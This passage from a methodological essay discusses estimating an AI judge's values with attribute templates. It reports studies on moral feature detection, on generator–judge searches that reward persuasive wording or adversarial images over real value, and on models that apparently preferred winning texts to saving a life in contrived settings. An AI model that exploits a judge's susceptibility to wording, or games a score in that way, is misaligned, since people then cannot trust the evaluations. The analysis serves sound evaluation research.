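In the example with invented utilities, the researcher could replace consent with a more basic attribute, whether anyone was operated on without agreeing. Surgery would then be worth 2, cash 1 and an operation without agreement −4. Adding these values would give the right utility for every programme, with no interaction term. However, the attributes would no longer vary independently, because a cash programme cannot include an operation.

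Generalists also point out that reasons can depend on context in a regular way. If a limited number of enablers and defeaters always work the same way, a formula can include them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy considers any principles that survived on these terms to be "cosmic accidents". An accidental pattern would fit the profiles in the study as well as any other, but it would give the researcher little reason to expect new outcomes to follow it. Holism is therefore harmless within a small design, where 16 numbers cover every possible context, but becomes a problem when the researcher applies the part-worths to outcomes with facts that were not in the template.

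### The order of events in a life

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) argues that a life can be better or worse than the sum of its moments. He compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and moves through early struggles to success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins blissfully and declines into a miserable old age. Even if both lives contain the same amount of momentary well-being, most people would think the improving life is better.

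Velleman thinks that later events change the meaning of earlier ones, not that later years simply count for more. Suppose that ten troubled years of marriage either end in divorce and a happy second marriage, or lead to happiness in the same marriage. Each day could be as good in one life as in the other, but if the marriage lasts, the bad years are the foundation of the good ones. Similarly, the meaning of a politician's years of struggle depends on whether they end in an election victory or end because the politician wins the lottery and retires.

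Critics explain these intuitions in several ways. Heathwood mentions that an upward trend may be valuable only for its effects. Readers may also not really accept that the two lives contain equal well-being, because they assume that an old person's misery must be worse than a child's. Velleman doubts this, since people who prefer the improving life would give the improvement itself as their reason.

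Hersch and Weltman (2022) give the most developed reply in *A new well-being atomism*. They argue that the value of a life is still the sum of the value of its moments, and they divide well-being at any moment into three parts: what the person enjoys at that moment, a part that depends on relevant facts about the past, and a part that depends on expectations about the future. Winning a Nobel Prize may produce little pleasure on the day, but years of earlier work can make that day, and every later one, more valuable. In the same way, each happy year of the marriage gains value from the bad years that led to it.

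Hersch and Weltman can still add up the values of items because they include the history in each item. This may work in philosophy, but it does not help a template that describes events separately. If the value of year eleven depends on the previous ten, a researcher cannot give "a happy year" a fixed part-worth.

The aid programme has a similar problem. Suppose two blind people each have 30 years to live. One has surgery after 15 years and can see for the rest of her life. The other has surgery immediately but loses her sight again after 15 years. The attribute list would show "Years it lasts: 15" for both. The researcher could add an attribute for the order, but this would not cover how an outcome came about, which is the difference between an election victory and a lottery win. A clinic that opens after local nurses have raised money for ten years differs from one built by a foreign donor,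 even if it opens on the same day and treats the same people.

Adding attributes for every such relation soon becomes impractical, since five events can occur in 120 orders and ten events in over 3.6 million. The alternative is to let the judge evaluate whole stories, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did when they gave the fixed text of each life story its own value. This keeps the narrative but does not explain why the judge prefers one story to another.

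### What a stated fact suggests

Readers of Velleman's two lives may fill in unstated facts, and a judge may do the same with any attribute in a template. When it reads that staff did not ask recipients, it may also infer that the clinic was careless or that patients received no follow-up care. Survey researchers call this a failure of information equivalence, meaning that a change intended to affect one fact also changes respondents' beliefs about others.

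Randomisation does not help, because the inference comes from the level itself. In a conjoint design, consent is unrelated to the stated number of people or years, but nothing makes it unrelated to what the judge imagines. If utilities are additive, the measured part-worth of an attribute is

$$\beta_{\text{measured}} = \beta_{\text{direct}} + \sum_j \Delta p_j\, v_j$$

where *v*ⱼ is the value of an unstated fact *j*, and Δ*p*ⱼ is the change in its probability, in the judge's estimation, when the attribute changes level. Suppose that consent is worth 0.6 by itself, and that follow-up care is worth 2. If consent makes the judge think follow-up care is 20 percentage points more likely, the measured part-worth of consent will be 0.6 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.0. Two-fifths of the apparent value of consent would be the value of medical care.

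Careful clinics probably do ask for consent more often, so the inference is reasonable, and a researcher who wants to predict how the judge will react to short news reports should keep it. It becomes an error, and should be removed, if the researcher wants to know how much the judge values consent for its own sake.

The simplest way to test for such an inference is to state the suspected fact in every description. If the part-worth of consent falls from 1.0 to 0.6 when every programme is said to provide follow-up care, the 0.4 difference was probably due to the judge inferring follow-up care from consent. The researcher can also describe a programme and ask the judge how likely it is that patients received follow-up care, then repeat the question with the other consent level. Neither method deals with inferences that the researcher hasn't thought of. The added line may also prompt other inferences,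 since mentioning follow-up care makes a programme sound well organised in general.

### Facts that someone has already picked out

A template also shows the judge which facts to consider. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) calls the facts in such descriptions "pre-highlighted". Moral vignettes usually leave out anything irrelevant, use loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and end with a question that makes the dilemma obvious. Readers also expect a story to mention only what matters, so they treat whatever it mentions as important.

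An attribute list draws even more attention to its facts because it contains almost nothing else. A judge may give consent a large weight when it has its own line, but overlook it on the sixth page of a project report.

In two experiments, Kilov and colleagues asked six language models and a group of people to advise the main character of a short story. Each respondent named up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them, explained why they mattered, recommended an action and said what further information would help. Other people then compared pairs of answers and decided which was better on each of these five tasks. A Bradley–Terry model converted their decisions into scores, with the human answers set at zero.

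The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published collections. In one, a doctor in a war zone has enough medicine for either a young child or an elderly patient. Four models scored significantly above people at identifying the relevant features: GPT-4o (0.33), o1 (0.24), DeepSeek V3 (0.17) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.14). Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well as people. No model was significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

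For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 stories based on an unpublished collection. GPT-4o had rewritten them to remove morally loaded language, and the relevant facts now appeared among irrelevant details. In one story, which does not use the word "neglect", a volunteer inspects the home of a family that wants to adopt a cat. It has rained recently, a train passes and dogs bark. The three children are thin and have holes in their clothes, and boxes and bags cover the floors.

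This time, Claude (−0.35), Gemini (−0.21) and DeepSeek (−0.14) were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features, and GPT-4o and o1 no longer had an advantage. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features. The quality of the reasons and conclusions did not differ significantly. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than other people.

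The reversal is striking but not very large. A score of 0.33 means readers would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one about 58% of the time, and a score of −0.35 means they would prefer Claude's about 41% of the time.

The cause is also uncertain, because the second experiment used entirely different stories rather than the same ones with the highlighting removed. Unlike the second set, the first was public and may have been in the models' training data. The human answers came from new respondents, and most of the readers who compared the answers lived in North America in the first experiment and in the United Kingdom in the second. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage with stories it had rewritten.

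All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may well be better at noticing what matters. The experiments are a good reason to test this separately, but they do not show how large the problem is for today's judges.

Highlighting can even be useful when a researcher wants to know how a judge weighs consent against the number of people, because it helps the judge notice both. But the resulting weights will exaggerate the importance of consent if the researcher uses them to predict how the judge will evaluate long reports in which it often misses the consent problem.

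### Testing for what is missing

The most direct test of a template is whether its part-worths predict the judge's choices between full narratives. For the aid programme, the researcher would collect accounts of real programmes and have someone record the four attributes of each. The accounts must not be based on the template, or they will contain only the facts it covers. The judge would then choose between pairs of full accounts, and the researcher would compare those choices with the ones the part-worths predict from the recorded attributes.

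Even perfect weights would not predict every choice, because the judge is not completely consistent. Suppose it repeats its choice 92% of the time when it sees the same pair again. If it errs equally often on every pair, Clayton and colleagues' formula puts its error rate at about 4%, so the best possible predictions would be right about 96% of the time. If the additive formula is right 74% of the time and a formula with interactions is right 79%, interactions account for 5 of the 22 percentage points between 74% and 96%. The remaining 17 come from facts outside the template, facts the judge overlooked in the longer text, or the writing itself.

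Matched narratives can help to separate these causes. The researcher writes two accounts with the same four attributes but different histories, such as a clinic that local nurses raised money for and one that a foreign donor built. If only these attributes mattered, the judge would be indifferent. If the judge prefers the nurses' clinic whichever account comes first, and still does when other writers retell both stories, something in the history affects its preference. To test whether the judge overlooks a fact, the researcher can move the sentence about consent from the first paragraph to the middle of a long paragraph, without changing the rest of the story. This also provides the comparison that Kilov and colleagues' experiments lacked.

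Researchers can also ask the judge what further information would be relevant, which was Kilov and colleagues' last question. This works just as well with an attribute list. In the first experiment, four of the six models answered it significantly better than people did, and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did so in the second. For the aid programme, a judge might ask about complications, the cost, or whether patients could have had the surgery elsewhere.

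However, a model can nearly always produce another question, and asking for a fact does not mean that the fact would change its choice. Yamin and colleagues also found that models have trouble describing the costs behind their own decisions. The answers are therefore best treated as a list of candidate attributes. The researcher can add each of the most frequently requested facts to the template as an attribute and estimate the part-worths again. If the complication rate has a large part-worth, it belongs in the template. If surgery also becomes more valuable once every description says that complications were rare, the judge's earlier choices probably reflected a higher assumed risk.

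## Using a fixed format inside a search for top-rated outcomes

Random wording effects mostly average out when a researcher estimates part-worths from many descriptions, but not in a generator–judge loop. The loop keeps the highest-scoring candidates, including any that scored high because of their wording.

### How selection magnifies wording effects

Suppose a search has 1,000 candidates, and each one's score is the value of its outcome plus a wording effect. The two parts are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because the parts are independent, their variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is on average about 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58.

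Value accounts for half the variance of the scores. On average, it therefore also accounts for half of any score's distance from the mean, and the winner's expected value is 2.29. The other 2.29 points come from wording. In general, if the standard deviations of value and wording are σᵥ and σ_w, the expected value of the winner is

$$3.24\,\sqrt{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_w^2}\;\times\;\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

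The first part of the formula is the winning score, and the fraction is the share of it that is due to value. The table applies it to three sizes of wording effect:

| Standard deviation of wording | Expected winning score | Share due to value | Expected value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.58 | 50% | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 80% | 2.90 |
| 0 | 3.24 | 100% | 3.24 |

Halving the wording effect lowers the winning score but raises the winner's value from about 2.3 to 2.9. Getting the same improvement by writing more candidates would take about 28,000 of them instead of 1,000.

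A fixed format may help less than this. In the invented example of the variance test, the facts had a variance of 1.00, the general effect of style 0.20, and the effect of style on particular outcomes 0.10. If every candidate had its own style, the top-rated of 1,000 would have an expected value of 2.84. A single format would remove only the general effect, which would raise the expected value to 3.09.

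Real loops may do worse than these calculations predict. If a few phrases raise the judge's rating far more than a bell curve would allow, the winning text will often contain one of them. A loop also revises its best candidates instead of drawing new ones at random. Making a text warmer takes one revision, while thinking of a better outcome may take many, so the wording part of the rating can grow faster than the value part.

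### What a search over free text found

The Center for AI Safety searched for a model's favourite text in *AI Wellbeing* using only forced choices. According to *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the method also has a self-updating buffer that keeps the search escalating, presumably because new candidates must compete with ever stronger ones.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) scored ordinary conversations differently. Models read two transcripts as if they had taken part in them and picked the one that had made them "more happy / less sad". They also rated their happiness after each conversation from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the ratings and the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.47.

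The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that models preferred texts about cosy afternoons to curing cancer. Models also chose a winning text over saving a human life, although the Center says this happened "in contrived settings".

These choices are alarming if they reflect what the models value, but the winning texts had gone through a long search for the wording the judge liked best. If the cure for cancer was described in a short, plain statement, the comparison favoured the afternoon. A fairer comparison would describe both outcomes in the same format, such as "One person spends a pleasant afternoon at home with family" and "Doctors save one person's life".

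The winning texts also made the models report more happiness and reply more positively, though the search had rewarded neither. The Center takes this as evidence that the measures reflect the same underlying state. However, the models were responding to the same warm prose each time, so the agreement doesn't show whether the scene or the writing had the effect. Williams argues that such tests also fail to distinguish a pleasant state from a preference, a value judgment or role-play.

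The researchers ran a similar search over images by adjusting the pixels directly. People saw only noise in the results, while the models described kittens, baby pandas and a smiling woman with a laughing baby. A search that can change its input freely may therefore end with something that no person would recognise as an outcome. This may also happen with text. According to the opinion blog post *When Will Enough Be Enough?* (The Posthumanist, 2026), the researchers also ran the text search without requiring a plausible scene, and the results did not look human.

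### Searching over attribute levels

The researcher can prevent such results by not letting the generator write anything. The search then chooses a level for each attribute, and a program puts the levels into the template. The aid programme has only 16 profiles, so the judge can compare them all. Eight attributes of ten levels each give 100 million profiles, so the search has to rely on a formula or try a small selection.

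If the formula is additive, the best profile has the best level of every attribute. For the aid programme, that is surgery for 10,000 people who agree to it, with results that last 30 years. The researcher could have identified this profile from the part-worths without a search.

If the search can choose any number of people, it will favor very large numbers. With the invented part-worths, each tenfold increase adds 0.8, so reaching 10 million people instead of 1,000 would add 3.2. Surgery, the longer duration and consent together add only 2.1, so the search would give up all three to reach 10 million people. It would also be relying on a curve that the researcher fitted only between 1,000 and 10,000. The outcome would be impossible as well, because no poor district has 10 million people who need eye surgery.

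An additive formula scores each level separately, so it doesn't penalize a profile whose levels are implausible together. A judge that reads the complete profile might rate it lower for that reason, or might take the numbers as given because the question is hypothetical.

The researcher can limit each attribute to the range used in the study and exclude impossible combinations. A budget is often a better limit, because it forces the search to make trade-offs. For example, $9 million can give 1,000 people $300 a year for 30 years, or 6,000 people the same yearly amount for 5 years. The invented judge rates 30 years of grants for 1,000 people as equal to 5 years for about 5,600 people, so it rates the 6,000-person option slightly higher.

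A small change in one part-worth would reverse that result. The larger number of people adds 0.8 log₁₀ 6, or 0.62, and the longer duration adds 0.60. If another template reduced the part-worth for ten times as many people from 0.8 to 0.75, the first figure would fall to 0.58 and the search would choose 30 years for 1,000 people instead. That change would hardly matter in a table of part-worths, but here it would mean that 5,000 fewer people receive a grant.

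Searching over levels stops a candidate from winning through its prose, since every candidate uses the same template. But the search can't find an outcome that the template can't describe, such as a clinic that trains local nurses to carry on the work.

### Weighted formulas and tournaments

A search over attribute levels can score candidates with a formula or have the judge compare them directly. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on lists of flights, headphones and university exam timetables. The language model read a person's priorities in plain English and had to find the item they would like best. For each task, an expert had written the priorities and ranked between 12 and 100 of the items.

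In the formula version, LISTEN-U, the language model proposes a weight for each numerical attribute. A program adds up the weighted attributes of every listed item and picks the item with the highest total. The model then reads that item's full description, criticises it and revises the weights, and the program scores the list again. Unlike part-worths, these weights are the model's own proposals.

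LISTEN-T runs a tournament in which the model picks the best item from each of several random batches, then picks the overall winner from the batch winners. The model never has to specify how much any attribute matters.

Jovine and colleagues ran each method 50 times with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To measure how well a linear formula suited each task, they generated 1,000 formulas with random weights and calculated the proportion that put the expert's favourite item first, which they call concordance.

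| Task | Items | Concordance | How the formula version did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam timetables | 4,938 | 0.001 | Best of all methods, after a poor start |
| Flights from Chicago to New York | 903 | 0.003 | Failed |
| Headphones | 77 | 0.232 | Very well |
| Flights from Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 0.326 | Very well |

The tournament was more consistent, and on every task it beat a random choice and a formula with equal weights. However, it did not always do as well as LISTEN-U.

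The success with exam timetables is surprising, because concordance was lowest there. Jovine and colleagues suggest that criticising one timetable at a time can guide the weights to a good result even if no linear formula fits the expert's preferences overall. A simpler explanation is that a random formula is less likely to pick any particular item from a list of 4,938 than from a list of 77. The random weights also ranged from −1 to 1, so about half of them had the wrong sign, and a formula that rewards clashes will not pick the expert's favourite. A linear formula with sensible weights may work quite well for the timetables despite the low concordance.

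A second test with headphones avoided this problem because the list stayed the same. Jovine and colleagues added strict requirements, such as a firm budget, to the priorities. Concordance fell from 0.232 to 0.053 and LISTEN-U did much worse, while the tournament did about as well as before. A weighted sum handles strict requirements badly because it lets a long battery life make up for a price over the budget.

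A judge that would never accept surgery without consent has a similar requirement. A search over aid programmes could use a formula to shorten a long list, but the judge should then compare the remaining programmes directly. Neither version of LISTEN had to handle impossible combinations, because the flights and headphones on its lists were real and a solver had produced workable timetables.

### Writing freely and converting the text

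A generator that writes freely can produce outcomes that nobody included in a list of levels. A second call to a language model can then convert each text into a canonical record, so that the judge reads only the record and not the generator's prose. Warmer writing then doesn't raise the score unless some of the warmth survives the conversion.

*TIGER* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to train a generator of research ideas. During training, a reward model predicts a score for each idea from a neutral rewrite with separate headings for the title, summary and description. A judge later compares pairs of ideas, also as neutral rewrites and without the names of the models that proposed them. The description is still prose, so a persuasive argument could remain there more easily than in a short slot for the number of people.

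Conversion can also introduce errors, such as leaving out a fact that matters. Suppose the generator describes a clinic that offers check-ups after surgery, but the record has no line for them. The check-ups then don't raise the score, and later revisions may drop them. Similarly, if the record leaves out complications, a high rate of them wouldn't lower the score, so the search could drift towards dangerous surgery without the scores showing it. *TIGER* drops the heading for a summary or description if that section is empty, which keeps the text tidy but gives the judge no sign that anything is missing.

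The converter may also invent facts. An advertisement might promise that "thousands will see again for decades", and the converter might record 10,000 people and 30 years. A plain description that gives the true figures of 4,000 people and 20 years would then be rated below the advertisement. If this happens often, the search will favour vague promises.

Errors that are rare among all candidates can be common among the top-rated ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates would each help 10,000 people and the other 950 would each help 1,000. If the converter wrongly records 10,000 for 2% of those 950, that adds 19 false records. The search will favour the 69 candidates recorded as helping 10,000 people, and 28% of those records are wrong.

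Finally, the converter may copy evaluative words into the slots, as in "What each person receives: life-changing sight-restoring surgery". Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, show that tone can affect choices even when no facts support it. Seven models wrote passages about two meaningless places with names such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and then chose where to continue. While a model dealt with one of the zones, the researchers added a pattern associated with good or bad feelings to its internal activity, which made its passages about that zone warmer or gloomier. When the model later processed the same transcript without the added pattern, the words alone still influenced its choice.

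The models had no information except the passages, so choosing the zone with the happier descriptions was reasonable. A single adjective beside four facts would probably have a smaller effect, but even a small effect can matter under repeated selection.

The researcher can keep the converter from copying adjectives by making it choose from a fixed list of levels. But this creates rounding errors. If the only choices are 1,000 and 10,000, the converter must record 4,000 people as one or the other. It can instead record exact numbers and use fixed lists only for the benefit and consent. To catch invented facts, the researcher can have the converter quote the words that support each entry and write "not stated" when there are none. Comparing the record with one made by another model that hasn't seen it also helps.

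The converter's errors are concentrated among the top-rated outcomes, so someone should check those by hand. Its accuracy on those outcomes matters more than its overall accuracy. Conversion doesn't improve the search if the converter's mistakes add as much variance to the scores as the original wording did.

### Finding out what the conversion changed

When a text scores much lower after conversion, the cause may be the loss of its persuasive wording, the loss of facts, or the judge's dislike of lists. The researcher can separate these by scoring versions in between. Here are invented scores out of 100 for one description of the aid programme:

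| Version | Score | Difference from the version above |
|---|---|---|
| Original prose | 88 | |
| Neutral prose, with two omitted facts restored | 76 | −12 |
| Neutral prose rewritten from the list | 70 | −6 |
| Attribute list | 61 | −9 |

The total drop is 27 points. The list form accounts for nine, the gap between the list and neutral prose that states the same facts. Restoring two facts that the converter missed, the check-ups and the low rate of complications, recovers another six. The remaining twelve come from replacing the original wording with neutral wording.

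These losses call for different responses. The twelve-point loss is the effect the researcher wanted to remove. The six-point loss is a mistake, and if the same facts are missing from many records, the template needs another line. The nine-point loss doesn't harm the search if the list form lowers every candidate's score by about the same amount. If it lowers some scores by three points and others by fifteen, it changes the ranking, and the judge should read neutral prose instead.

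The points assigned to each change depend on the order of the steps. The calculation above measures the effect of the list form while the two facts are missing, then the effect of adding the facts in prose. The researcher could instead add the facts to the list first. If the list then scored 64, the facts would account for three points and the list form for twelve, although both orders end at 76. The two orders give the same split only if the effects are additive. If they aren't, the researcher can report both results or average them, which here gives 4.5 points for the facts and 10.5 for the list form.

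The twelve points attributed to wording are also a remainder, so they include the effect of any fact the rewrite left out without anyone noticing, as well as whatever the judge infers from the original's tone. A neutral rewrite may not exist, and another writer's version might score 73 or 79 instead of 76.

Chance can distort the figures too. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.8, so the six points for lost facts could easily be two or ten. If the original text won a search, it probably won partly because of a lucky score. The researcher should have the judge score it again before making the comparison, or the luck will be counted as part of the effect of wording.
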